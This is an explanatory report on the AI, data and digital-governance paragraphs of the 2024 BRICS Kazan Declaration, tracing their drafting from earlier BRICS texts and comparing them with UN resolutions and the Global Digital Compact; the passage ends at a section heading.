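# The BRICS Kazan Declaration of 2024 and its provisions on artificial intelligence

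## What is the Kazan Declaration, and how did AI come to be in it?

The *Kazan Declaration* is the joint statement that the leaders of the BRICS countries adopted on 23 October 2024 at their annual summit in Kazan, Russia. Its 134 paragraphs cover subjects ranging from the war in Gaza to the trade in rough diamonds, and three of them mention artificial intelligence (AI). BRICS leaders had written about AI in 2022 but left it out in 2023. Their communications ministers wrote about it at length in September 2024, less than four weeks before the Kazan summit, and parts of the leaders' declaration closely follow the ministers' wording.

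### BRICS and how it decides

BRICS takes its name from the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Bank of Russia's page *BRICS* dates the group to 2006, when the first four came together, and South Africa's entry to December 2010. The membership stayed at five for more than a decade. BRICS (2023), the Johannesburg II Declaration of that August, invited Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to become full members from 1 January 2024. The Russian news agency TASS reported that Argentina changed its mind after Javier Milei became president. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the Emirates joined on schedule, bringing the membership to nine.

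Saudi Arabia's membership status was unclear until the summit. In January 2024 South Africa's foreign minister, Naledi Pandor, said that the kingdom had joined. A Saudi official promptly told Reuters that it had not yet answered the invitation, according to Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia not yet responded to BRICS invitation, Saudi official source says* (2024). In mid-October the Russian foreign ministry walked back a reference to Saudi Arabia as a member, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank. At Kazan the Saudi foreign minister spoke only of a stronger partnership with the group.

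Sources still disagree about whether Saudi Arabia is a member. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) wrote two weeks after the summit that Saudi Arabia had yet to accept its invitation, and the Bank of Russia lists it as an "invited country". But BRICS Games' *About Games*, a page for the sports event that Russia hosted in 2024, counts it as a member from 1 January of that year. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, by a Fudan University team under Jiang (2026), does the same. That was the entry date in the invitation, which may be where the higher member count comes from. However, the Saudi government's own statements indicate that it had not joined, and nine is the better figure for October 2024. The Kazan Declaration doesn't list the members. Its opening says only "We, the Leaders of BRICS countries", whereas the leaders of 2023 had named all five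 of their countries in their opening paragraph.

BRICS has no founding treaty, budget or permanent secretariat, according to the website of Brazil's 2025 presidency. Members take turns chairing the group for a year, and the chair hosts the summit and steers the drafting of its declaration. Russia's year as chair involved more than a hundred meetings, about twenty of them between ministers, according to the Russian chairship's website. Each government has a "sherpa", an official who prepares the leaders' meetings and handles day-to-day coordination.

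BRICS makes all decisions by consensus, so in practice any member can veto any sentence. ISDP (2024), a Stockholm research institute, notes that even the five original members have diverging ambitions for the group. A text that India and China, or Iran and the United Arab Emirates, can all accept will tend to use noncommittal verbs. In the Kazan Declaration, the leaders often "encourage", "acknowledge", "take note" and "look forward".

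The declaration has political force but creates no legal duties, because there is no BRICS treaty behind it and the text contains no ratification procedure and no penalty for a government that ignores it. The Brazilian presidency's website describes leaders' declarations and ministerial statements as "a legacy of shared decisions and positions". A member that departs from one can expect the others to quote it back. A later chair can build on it or quietly drop it, and both have happened to the group's wording on AI.

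### The summit and its declaration

The summit ran from 22 to 24 October 2024 under the theme "Strengthening Multilateralism for Just Global Development and Security". It was the first with the four new members. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, took part by video after a fall at home, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, came as a guest. Türkiye was the first NATO member to attend, and it applied to join the group. The European Parliamentary Research Service judged the meeting a diplomatic success for Russia because it let Vladimir Putin show that the country was not isolated. The leaders adopted their declaration on the second day. On the third, they met a wider group of governments from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Middle East.

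After five introductory paragraphs the declaration has four thematic parts, of very unequal length.

| Part | Paragraphs | Main subjects | Paragraphs that name AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1–5 | The summit, the "BRICS spirit", a new category of partner countries | None |
| A more just and democratic world order | 6–23 | Reform of the UN, world trade and the IMF; sanctions; climate; human rights | None |
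| Global and regional stability and security | 24–56 | Armed conflicts, disarmament, terrorism, crime, security of digital technology | None |
| Economic and financial cooperation | 57–118 | Finance, trade, data, the digital economy, energy, health, science | 71, 77, 78 |
| People-to-people exchanges | 119–134 | Culture, sport, youth, business, thanks to the chair | None |

Three of the declaration's 134 paragraphs, a little over 2 percent, mention AI. Paragraph 71 is mainly about data governance, and paragraph 77 covers the digital economy, from 5G to satellites, before it reaches AI. Only paragraph 78 has AI as its main subject; by comparison, the conservation of big cats also has one paragraph to itself. Paragraph 79 does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but it is relevant because it covers the BRICS Institute of Future Networks (BIFN), which has a study group on AI.

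At Kazan, the leaders treated AI mainly as a development issue. Only three paragraphs of the declaration cover it, all in the economic part. Paragraph 71 comes between supply chains and e-commerce, and paragraphs 77 and 78 come between industrial policy and energy. In the security part, the leaders wrote about malicious uses of digital technology and about disinformation without naming AI, and they did not discuss its military use anywhere in the declaration.

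### AI in earlier BRICS declarations

Two years earlier, under China's chairship, the leaders had devoted paragraph 57 of the Beijing Declaration of 23 June 2022 to AI (BRICS, 2022). They took note that big data and AI "may play an important role towards sustainable development" and supported exchanges of information and technical cooperation. They also recalled an earlier declaration by their communications ministers, so summit declarations were already drawing on the ministers' meetings.

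In the rest of the paragraph, the leaders called for cooperation to build trust, transparency and accountability, with particular attention to marginalized and vulnerable groups. They listed their worries as "privacy, manipulation, bias, human-robot interaction, employment, effects and singularity among others". In debates about AI, the singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer foresee or control what follows. The word is unusual in a communiqué between governments, and the leaders did not define it. They encouraged members to share best practices and carry out comparative studies "toward developing a common governance approach" that would guide members on the ethical and responsible use of AI.

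A year later, the Johannesburg II Declaration did not mention AI in any of its 94 paragraphs. The leaders praised "the dynamism of the digital economy" and welcomed a working group on it. They also wrote about training for the "New Industrial Revolution", and about crime and security in information and communications technologies (ICTs, the usual diplomatic term for digital technology). They repeated the Beijing paragraph on ICT security almost word for word and borrowed heavily from the Beijing passage on the digital economy, but left out the paragraph on AI.

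The reason it was dropped is not clear. The South African Government's *Minister Mondli Gungubele delivers opening address at BRICS Ministers of Communication meeting* (2023) had announced that the communications ministers' declaration of that August would form part of the summit's. As chair, South Africa gave priority to trade with Africa, education and skills, and the summit was also occupied with the decision on new members. China, at least, was still interested in AI. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2023), delivered on the day of the declaration, Xi told the other leaders that BRICS had agreed to launch an AI study group "at an early date". He said that the group's task should include closer technological cooperation and that members should develop "AI governance frameworks and standards with broad-based consensus". BRICS had therefore agreed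 to the study group by 23 August 2023, although the leaders' joint text of that day does not mention it.

### The BRICS Institute of Future Networks

The study group belongs to BIFN, which is called an institute but is a network of national branches under a common council. Each member government decides which body will serve as its branch. In *International Telecommunication Union (ITU) Telecom World Conference*, the South African minister Lindiwe Sisulu said that member states would set up their own chapters and that a council would make the decisions.

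The communications ministers approved BIFN at their fourth meeting, in September 2018, according to Xinhua Silk Road, a Chinese state information service. China was the first to open its branch, in Shenzhen in August 2019. Ma (2019) reported in *New institute to map out future networks*, a *China Daily* article, that the branch was to study policy on 5G, the industrial internet, connected vehicles, information security and AI.

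Progress after that was slow. In June 2022 officials agreed on a work plan for the BIFN council, according to BRICS PartNIR Innovation Center's *The 2nd Meeting of BRICS Working Group on ICT Cooperation Held* (2022). By September 2024, six years after approving the institute, the ministers were still encouraging all members to nominate branches. They had decided on four study groups, on AI, next-generation communications, the internet in industry, and electromagnetic radiation. The groups' terms of reference were still in draft, and the ministers urged the groups to start work "immediately".

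BRICS technology plans have a record of stalling. World Politics Review's *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too* cites an undersea cable, meant to bypass the United States and Europe, that was never built. BIFN had at least established a council and a Chinese branch. But as far as the ministers' account shows, the AI study group that the leaders would cite at Kazan had been agreed on, and its paperwork was still to be completed.

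### The Innopolis declaration

The communications ministers met on 27 September 2024 in Innopolis, a technology town near Kazan. It was their tenth meeting and the first since the enlargement, and Russia chose the topic "Sovereignty vs Connectivity: looking for balance". The declaration that BRICS (2024) published afterwards has 51 paragraphs. Thirteen of them, numbers 9 to 21, form a chapter on AI, which comes before the chapters on digital infrastructure and skills.

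The ministers began with the economic promise of AI, which they saw as the start of a new technological revolution and industrial transformation. They committed to exchanging information and building consensus through dialogue, and favoured an approach that is inclusive, fair, "development-oriented", transparent, responsible and ethical. They aimed to improve lives and narrow digital divides through safe applications in fields such as health, education and public services. They also expected shared experience to help smaller businesses adopt AI faster.

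Paragraph 12 is the most politically pointed. The ministers declared that the right of all countries to "develop and use AI on an equal basis" deserves respect and protection, and they called on the international community to help developing countries build capacity, meaning the skills, infrastructure and institutions that AI requires. They did not name anyone who threatens that right. Jiang's team openly complains that BRICS countries face constraints in high-end chips and advanced algorithms while Western states have more influence over the rules, and the ministers' sentence fits that complaint. But it also suits a government that has no dispute with Washington and only wants a share in the technology, which probably made agreement easier. The ministers did not say whether the right obliges anyone to sell chips, share models or pay for data centres.

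The Kazan Declaration revised the 2022 Beijing list of AI risks. "Manipulation" became "information manipulation", "bias" became "algorithmic biases", and "employment" became "unemployment". "Effects", which seems to be missing a word in the Beijing text, became "effects of autonomy", presumably the consequences of letting systems act without human direction. Privacy, human-robot interaction and "singularity" stayed. Generative AI, which produces text and images, was added, reflecting the technology's progress since mid-2022.

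In 2022 the leaders had wanted work towards a common governance approach, but in 2024 the ministers proposed only regular consultations on AI, either directly between members or through the BIFN study group. They set no standards for the risks they named and assigned no body to monitor them.

Three paragraphs concern national projects. Russia had proposed an AI alliance as a platform for private companies, and China had proposed a centre for AI development and cooperation. Both invited interested parties from the other members to join. The third project was Russia's AI Code of Ethics, a set of recommended principles for trusted development. The ministers "note" each project, which is about the weakest verb available in diplomatic drafting. It acknowledges that a proposal exists without committing anyone to it. Elsewhere in the chapter they use a warmer verb, "welcome", for members' efforts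 to build a safe and reliable AI ecosystem. The choice of "note" may reflect reluctance to adopt one member's project as the group's own, or just ordinary caution about projects still being planned.

In October, the leaders adopted only some of the ministers' text. Their paragraph on BIFN follows the ministers' wording closely, including the draft terms of reference, and they kept the study group as a channel for consultations. They also kept help for developing countries and the reference to the UN resolution on AI capacity building. The Kazan Declaration omits the equal right to develop AI, the singularity and all three national projects.

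In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI proposed by the United States, and in July it adopted one on AI capacity building proposed by China. On 22 September, five days before the ministers met in Innopolis, it also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI.

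## What do the paragraphs on AI, data and digital development say?

The Kazan Declaration first mentions AI in paragraph 71, which is about data. The BRICS leaders begin by saying they are "concerned" at how fast digital technology is entering every part of human life. They say developing countries need "fair, inclusive and equitable" data governance to benefit from the digital economy and from new technologies such as AI. Data governance here means the rules on who may collect, store, use and transfer data.

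The leaders called for a global framework that would settle principles for all of this and let different countries' rules work together without being identical. Most ambitiously, it would also share the "monetary and non-monetary benefits of data" with developing countries. If a company trained a medical AI system on patient records from a poorer country, that country might expect a payment, or perhaps free use of the system. In paragraph 17, the leaders similarly wanted the benefits of using biodiversity to be shared fairly. But they gave no formula for sharing the benefits of data, and they did not say who would pay or which forum would write the rules.

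The leaders also took no side on whether data should move freely across borders or stay in the country where companies collect it, and listed both storage and transfer as matters for the framework. In the US-led UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), governments had agreed to work towards "trusted cross-border data flows". The Kazan leaders mentioned data flows without that goal and put more emphasis on who benefits from them. The BRICS leaders repeated the Kazan sentence on fair data governance word for word in their AI statement of July 2025.

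### National segments of the internet, and talks on AI

Paragraph 77 addresses several other digital issues before AI. The leaders linked digital connectivity to growth and repeated the communications ministers' sentence about 5G and satellites. They praised "digital public infrastructure", shared systems such as digital identity and online payments that governments and companies can use to build services. They then encouraged members to explore joint work to protect "national segments of the Internet".

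Calling the part of the internet inside one country a "national segment" implies that the country's government looks after it, although the internet's cables and data routes cross borders. The phrase came from the Innopolis declaration, in which the BRICS ministers had encouraged stronger cooperation to keep these segments stable and secure. The leaders were more cautious, asking members only to "explore the possibility" of joint activities, which must respect national laws on "any aspects of Internet use, including security ones". The leaders did not distinguish between preventing cyberattacks and filtering foreign websites, so a government with either aim can accept this wording.

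AI appears in the paragraph's final sentence, where the leaders encouraged "policy exchanges and dialogues" aimed at an "effective global governance framework, based on broad consensus". Reporting that BRICS called for global AI rules at Kazan would therefore overstate what the leaders agreed.

The aim of a global framework for AI governance was new. The ministers had not mentioned one in September, and in 2022 the leaders had looked only towards a common approach for BRICS members. The aim was added in the weeks before the summit. The closest earlier wording is Xi Jinping's appeal in 2023 for AI governance frameworks with "broad-based consensus", so China may have contributed to the text. The leaders did not say how broad the consensus would have to be, whether the framework would be binding or where governments would negotiate it. They listed boosting national economies as its first purpose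 and reducing risks as its second. This paragraph of the declaration does not mention the UN, but the next one does.

### The UN, capacity building and a study group yet to start

At the start of paragraph 78, the leaders recognised that rapid technological change, including in AI, could bring "new opportunities for socioeconomic development". They took this clause, with little change, from the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as resolution 78/311. In the same sentence, the Assembly also warned that improper or malicious design and use of AI could pose risks. The leaders left out that warning, although they had already listed some risks in paragraph 77.

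The leaders encouraged more international discussion, supported an "important role" for the UN in global AI governance and welcomed resolution 78/311. In September, the ministers had only noted the UN's efforts, including the resolution. The ministers had also wanted the international community to help developing countries build capacity, whereas the leaders looked forward to "BRICS cooperation" for this purpose. No member offered money, computing power or training places in the text.

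In paragraph 78, the leaders pointed to the "established" BIFN study group for consultations on AI, though in paragraph 79 they were still encouraging BIFN's study groups "to start working". They dropped the ministers' word "immediately" and added "as appropriate" to the request that members take part. The rest of paragraph 79 has little on AI. The leaders repeated the ministers' appeal for national branches and recognised the efforts of another group, which was planning a platform for digital public goods, such as openly shared software.

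### Resolution 78/311 and its American counterpart

China proposed resolution 78/311, and 27 other countries, including Egypt and Iran, sponsored the original draft. By its adoption on 1 July 2024, it had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. They included the United States and every BRICS member except India, according to the UN General Assembly's list of sponsors. India did not block the resolution, which the Assembly adopted without a vote, according to the UN's press release on that day's meetings, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*.

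The resolution is mostly about practical help. The Assembly encouraged developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to offer training, joint research laboratories and AI capacity-building centres. It also encouraged them to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which requires the owner's consent. Under the resolution, governments should consider the benefits and risks of open-source AI, take account of many languages in the data used to train large language models, and act against algorithmic bias. UN agencies should give tailored assistance, but only within their existing mandates and resources. The one firm deadline is for a report the Assembly requested from the Secretary-General, at its session beginning in September 2025, on the particular difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity.

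The UN General Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that US actions did not foster such an environment, ABC News reported. He was objecting to a US Treasury proposal to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The Kazan leaders did not repeat the Assembly's phrase in their AI paragraphs. They came closest in paragraph 54, on ICT security, where they named no country but opposed "unilateral actions" that could undermine international cooperation and global supply chains.

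The leaders left out resolution 78/265, which the United States had introduced in March. The Assembly also adopted it without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Fu called the two resolutions complementary, and they overlap a good deal. Neither is binding, both cover only civilian AI, and in both the Assembly resolved to narrow the digital divides between countries. In July the Assembly concentrated on what developing countries need in order to build and use AI, while in March it recommended much more about the systems themselves. It called on states to stop using AI that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, and it encouraged testing before deployment, incident reporting by users, labels for AI-generated content and human oversight of automated decisions.

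The leaders gave no reason for naming only the Chinese resolution. Its subject suited a paragraph on capacity building, and a BRICS member had proposed it. Support within the group may also have mattered. According to the UN General Assembly's list, seven of the nine members sponsored the American resolution, but Russia and Iran did not. China had joined the sponsors only "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg (2024). A declaration drafted under Russia's chairship was unlikely to praise the American text. Still, the omission wasn't a rejection, because the Chinese resolution of July, which the leaders welcomed, reaffirmed the American one of March in its preamble.

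### Why only "an important role" for the UN?

The declaration mentions the UN and its agencies in many places, and its wording on AI is noticeably weaker than on most other subjects.

| Subject | Paragraph | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The international system as a whole | 6 | "central role" of the UN |
| Climate change | 16 | UN climate convention as "the primary and legitimate international forum" |
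| Counter-terrorism | 47 | "central and coordinating role" of the UN |
| ICT security | 54 | "leading role" of the UN in promoting dialogue |
| Infectious diseases | 93 | "central coordinating role" of the World Health Organization |
| AI governance | 78 | "an important role" for the UN |

In paragraph 78, the leaders did not mention any UN committee, negotiation or treaty on AI. They were more specific about ICT security, the closest comparison. They described a UN working group, set up for 2021 to 2025, as the "sole global and inclusive mechanism" in that field. They wanted a single permanent body, led by states, to succeed it and report to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. They also looked forward to the adoption of a UN convention against cybercrime, and supported discussions on a universal legal framework.

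The leaders did not explain the difference, so any explanation is interpretation. The simplest is that they copied the phrase from the preamble of resolution 78/311, where the UN General Assembly recognised that the UN system "has an important role to play" in AI capacity building. They had already taken the opening of paragraph 78 from that preamble. If so, they gave the UN a larger role than the wording suggests, because they extended the phrase from capacity building to AI governance in general. The Assembly used "central and coordinating role" only for the UN's part in international development cooperation.

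Another possibility is that the wording was a compromise. In July, Fu had said that China wanted to highlight the UN's "central role" in AI governance. If China still wanted that in October, at least one other member presumably preferred something milder, perhaps to leave room for the G20, BRICS or national rules. India did not sponsor the Chinese resolution, 78/311, but this is weak evidence that India was that member, since it let the resolution pass and had sponsored the American one.

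The leaders may also have just been describing how things stood. The UN had been discussing ICT security in a dedicated working group for more than three years, while the General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI only seven months before the summit. Of the three explanations, the texts best support the one that the phrase was borrowed. The phrase could also have been a compromise, because members would have found it easy to agree on wording that none of them had blocked at the UN.

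### How much do the verbs commit anyone to?

The table lists the verbs roughly from strongest to weakest. Diplomats have no official ranking, but some verbs clearly express stronger demands than others.

| Verb | Force | Use in paragraphs 71 and 77 to 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Call for | Demands action, often by others | A global framework for data governance |
| Support | Backs a role or a body | The UN's role in AI governance; the work of BIFN |
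| Encourage | Invites voluntary action | AI dialogue and consultations; joint work on digital infrastructure; national branches of BIFN |
| Welcome | Approves of something already done | Resolution 78/311 |
| Look forward to | Expresses a hope | BRICS help for developing countries on AI capacity |

The leaders used their strongest verb for data governance and their weakest for the one form of practical help they expected BRICS itself to provide. In most of the AI passages, the wording falls between these, and the leaders encourage discussion.

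The leaders were much firmer on some other subjects. In paragraph 67, they tasked their finance ministers and central bank governors with continuing work on local currencies and payment systems and reporting back by the next presidency. In paragraph 55, they cited a directory of contact points that national bodies can use to reach each other after ICT incidents. On AI, they set no date for the global framework, committed no money to capacity building, created no new body and required no minister to report to the next summit. A member could take no action on paragraphs 77 to 79 without breaking a promise.

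### Which risks did the leaders name, and what did they leave out?

The leaders' list of AI risks consists of malicious use, misinformation, privacy leakage, prejudice and discrimination. Much of this rewords the list the BRICS ministers had made at Innopolis, which included privacy, "information manipulation" and "algorithmic biases". The leaders added malicious use and dropped generative AI, human-robot interaction, unemployment, "effects of autonomy" and "singularity". They also dropped the words "among others", which had shown that the ministers' list was not exhaustive.

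Some of these omissions result from compressing thirteen paragraphs into a few sentences, but they also follow a pattern. The leaders mostly kept the risks of people using AI to cause harm and of systems that are biased or leak data. They dropped the two risks related to human control, autonomy and the singularity, as well as unemployment. They did write about skills for "the future of work" and about the regulation of platform jobs in paragraph 108, but without mentioning AI.

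The leaders dealt with misinformation more fully in paragraph 56, again without mentioning AI. They expressed "serious concern" about the spread of disinformation, fake news and hate speech, especially on digital platforms. They wanted a free flow of "accurate fact-based information" and better media literacy, and they mentioned freedom of opinion and expression alongside state sovereignty. They did not address who decides what is accurate, a question on which governments that prize free expression would disagree with those that prize control. They also proposed no technical remedy, whereas the Assembly had encouraged watermarks and labels that help people recognise AI-generated content in resolution 78/265.

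The declaration's most conspicuous omission is military AI. Both UN resolutions explicitly exclude the subject, so the leaders could not have borrowed wording on it from them. The leaders were willing to address other military technology. In paragraph 45 they supported negotiations on a legal instrument against weapons in outer space, and in paragraph 32 they condemned the detonation of handheld communication devices in Beirut the month before. China had also been willing to discuss military AI elsewhere. In July, Fu told reporters that the military side of AI was "very important" and backed the idea of a General Assembly resolution on it.

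The leaders also did not discuss loss of control, the danger that people might become unable to direct or stop an AI system. The paragraphs do not provide for testing advanced models before release or for reporting accidents. The leaders did not say what a system would have to do to qualify under their "human-centred" approach, and the AI paragraphs do not mention human rights.

The leaders gave the companies that develop AI no role in these provisions. Paragraphs 71 and 77 to 79 are about states, the UN and BRICS bodies, and they do not require developers to assess models, disclose anything or answer for harm. The UN General Assembly's American-led resolution was not strict with companies either, but in it governments did encourage the private sector to follow the law and act in line with the UN's principles on business and human rights.

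## How does the declaration relate to the UN's Global Digital Compact?

None of the Kazan Declaration's 134 paragraphs mentions the Global Digital Compact or the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement to which the compact is annexed. The UN General Assembly had adopted both on 22 September 2024, a month before the BRICS leaders met, at the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting on reforming international cooperation. Russia, the BRICS chair, had objected. The declaration still calls for much of what governments had agreed at the UN, and one of its sentences also appears in the compact. The two texts differ most on the internet, human rights, and the proper role of companies and civil society.

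### What governments agreed in the compact

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* covers only civilian digital technology. Governments set five objectives in it: to close digital divides, spread the benefits of the digital economy, make the online world safe and respectful of human rights, improve data governance, and strengthen the international governance of AI.

In the Global Digital Compact, UN member states planned two new institutions for AI. An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would assess evidence of the technology's impact, risks and opportunities. A Global Dialogue on AI Governance would bring together governments, companies, researchers and other interested groups alongside existing UN meetings. Member states gave neither institution the power to make rules, and they left the details to later negotiations led by one developed and one developing country.

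Governments also committed to helping developing countries build, use and govern AI. They encouraged partnerships that offer training and widen access to open AI models, training data and computing power. They asked the Secretary-General to devise options for voluntary funding, taking into account a UN advisory body's recommendation for a Global Fund on AI, but they promised no sums of money.

Governments asked an existing UN body, the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, to set up a working group on data. They encouraged the group to report to the General Assembly no later than the session that began in September 2026. Its recommendations might cover basic principles, ways to make national and international data systems work together, sharing the benefits of data, and safe and trusted data flows.

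### The vote of 22 September 2024

Russia tried to stop the adoption of the Pact on the morning of the summit. Its representative asked the Assembly to keep negotiating or, failing that, to accept an amendment, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024). The amendment would have barred the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State" (quoted in Ultes, *Vote by UN General Assembly on motion for no action*, 2024). Russia complained that the Pact did not reflect this principle, which is already in the UN Charter.

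The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, so the Assembly never voted on the amendment itself. According to Ultes, another 28 states did not take part. Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport (2024), in *Summit of the Future Highlights*, describe the result as a vote on the amendment, but the official record shows a vote on the motion. The distinction matters because a government could support non-interference and still not want to reopen the text. Mexico's representative backed the motion but said that Mexico, too, would have liked to propose amendments.

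Six of the nine BRICS members (Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) voted for the motion, opposing Russia, which was chairing the group. Russia and Iran voted against it. China abstained, as did Saudi Arabia, which had not taken up its invitation to join BRICS.

The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. Russia's representative had already said that, without the amendment, Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus on the Pact and the compact. A government that dissociates itself lets a text pass but states on the record that it does not join the agreement.

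Russia's main complaint was about procedure. Its representative said that delegations had never met to negotiate the Pact paragraph by paragraph, and that the coordinators had included provisions dictated mainly by Western countries. Russia objected in particular to provisions on disarmament, the participation of non-governmental organisations in the UN's work, and the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. It did not give AI as a reason for its opposition. Venezuela's representative, also speaking for Iran and Syria, blamed "certain Western States" for the lack of consensus.

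Although China abstained, it did not reject the compact. On 7 October, sixteen days before the leaders adopted the Kazan Declaration, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Assembly that the Pact and the compact had "sent a clear political signal" on AI governance. According to the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), Fu urged governments to maintain the UN's "leading role" in this field and to develop international rules that all countries recognise. He also warned against letting a small bloc monopolise the governance of new technologies.

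### Did Russia's objections keep the compact out?

BRICS decides by consensus, which probably explains the omission. Russia had dissociated itself from the compact, Iran had voted with Russia, and either could have vetoed a sentence praising it. Russia also steered the drafting as chair. Members that supported the compact had little reason to insist on such a sentence, because the leaders could endorse the UN's work on AI by citing resolution 78/311, which no member had opposed.

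The leaders gave no reason for the omission, so this explanation is an inference from the votes and from the way BRICS works. In paragraph 24 they welcomed their foreign ministers' joint statement of 10 June 2024, but the ministers issued it three months before the compact was adopted, so it could not show how members would treat the finished text.

Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. In paragraph 95, the leaders welcomed the outcome of a high-level meeting on drug-resistant infections at the same UN session, so the drafters could evidently include new UN agreements when members wanted them.

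But the leaders did not always leave out subjects they disagreed on. The war in Ukraine divided members far more seriously, yet the leaders wrote in paragraph 36 that they "recall national positions" on it. They could have written a similarly neutral sentence about the compact. Russia's objections therefore probably explain why the leaders did not welcome the compact, but don't fully explain why they didn't mention it.

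### How do the two texts compare?

| Subject | Global Digital Compact | Kazan Declaration | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN's role in AI | "An important role", with a panel and a dialogue | "An important role", with no institutions named | Same phrase, less detail at Kazan |
| AI capacity building | International partnerships and options for voluntary funding | BRICS cooperation, with no funding | Same aim, weaker means |
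| Data governance | A UN working group | A call for a global framework | Similar subjects, but no forum named at Kazan |
| Internet | A network that is open and global | Security of "national segments" under national law | Conflicting emphasis |
| Human rights and non-state participants | Human rights law applies; companies and civil society take part | Neither appears in the AI paragraphs | Kazan silent |

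The Kazan Declaration and the compact share a phrase about the UN's role, which suggests that the compact may have influenced the declaration. Both use the phrase for AI governance in general, whereas resolution 78/311 uses it only for capacity building. The compact is therefore the closer match, although the leaders drew on the resolution elsewhere in the same paragraph of the declaration.

The passage on digital public infrastructure is stronger evidence. In paragraph 77, BRICS leaders acknowledged its potential to "deliver services at scale and increase social and economic opportunities for all". Apart from the opening "We acknowledge that", their sentence is identical to one in the compact. The drafters may have copied it from the compact, or the drafters of both documents may have used an older text. Either way, Russia and Iran accepted a sentence at Kazan that also appears in an agreement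 whose adoption they had contested a month earlier.

The Kazan Declaration calls for a data framework covering the same four subjects that governments had suggested for the UN working group. It is more demanding about the benefits of data, which it wants the framework to "distribute", while the Global Digital Compact proposes only "considerations of sharing the benefits of data". The declaration leaves out the aim of letting data flow "with trust", which the compact stresses. It also names no forum for discussing the framework, although the UN had just chosen a body to start the discussion.

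The declaration and the compact don't conflict on capacity building. In the compact, governments promised to promote cooperation between developing countries as well as between richer and poorer ones. If BRICS members trained each other's engineers or shared computing power, they would be carrying out the compact, even without citing it. But the leaders at Kazan asked nobody to look for funding for such work.

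The declaration and the compact differ on the internet. In the compact, governments agreed that the internet must be "open, global, interoperable, stable and secure", and committed to preventing its fragmentation and refraining from shutdowns. The leaders at Kazan were instead concerned with securing national segments of the internet under national law. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can protect its networks and also keep them open. But a government that cut its citizens off from foreign websites could defend this far more easily with the Kazan wording than with the compact. The compact still leaves some room for national differences, because governments agreed to carry it out while "respecting national policies and priorities".

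The compact refers to human rights throughout. Governments promised to uphold international human rights law from the design of a technology to its retirement, and they called on companies to assess their effects on human rights and provide remedies for abuses. They also promised to promote "robust human oversight" of AI. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, critics still argued that the objectives lacked a firm basis in human rights law, and the wording became vaguer as negotiators sought consensus.

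The Kazan Declaration covers human rights mainly in paragraph 21, which does not mention technology. It calls on governments to protect rights in a "non-selective, non-politicised" way and gives the right to development the same weight as other rights. The compact also includes the right to development, so the two texts differ less in which rights they recognise than in whether they apply those rights to the design and use of AI.

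Governments described the compact's approach as "multi-stakeholder", meaning that companies, researchers, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside states. The Kazan leaders supported contacts between experts and civil society groups, and endorsed a Civil BRICS Council in paragraph 132, but they gave these groups no role in AI governance. This omission is consistent with Russia's objection to the compact's provisions on non-governmental organisations. However, it would be wrong to attribute Russia's view to BRICS as a whole, because six other members had voted to go ahead with the compact.

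### Later BRICS declarations

At their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders wrote that they "take note of the adoption" of the Pact for the Future and its two annexes, including the compact, which they mentioned by name. The statement appears in a paragraph on reforming global governance, according to the text on PMIndia, the Indian prime minister's website. At Kazan, they had used the warmer verb "welcome" for resolution 78/311.

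The Rio wording suggests that the omission at Kazan was partly due to Russia's chairmanship. Russia and Iran still had a veto in 2025, but they accepted a neutral mention less than nine months after the Kazan summit. By then the chair had passed to Brazil, which had voted for the no-action motion at the UN. Indonesia, which BRICS (2025) welcomed as a member at Rio, had also voted for the motion.

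The group's new partner countries, which cooperate with BRICS without being full members, were less united. Of the ten that BRICS named at Rio, Nigeria and Uganda had supported the motion, Belarus had opposed it, and Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Thailand had abstained. Uzbekistan and Vietnam do not appear in the roll call.

At their summit in New Delhi in September 2026, the leaders reused much of the Rio paragraph but dropped the sentence on the Pact and the compact. In the version published by the Chilean news outlet El Ciudadano, *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), paragraph 7 goes straight from the commitment to reform global governance to the need to adapt international relations to "contemporary realities". In the Rio text, the sentence came between these two passages. Zhang's (2026) summary of the declaration, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration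 at summit in New Delhi*, does not mention the compact either.

The change may reflect timing rather than new opposition to the compact. When the BRICS leaders noted the compact's adoption at Rio, it was less than a year old. By September 2026 the adoption was no longer recent, and the General Assembly had already set up the panel and the dialogue.

### BRICS members and the UN panel

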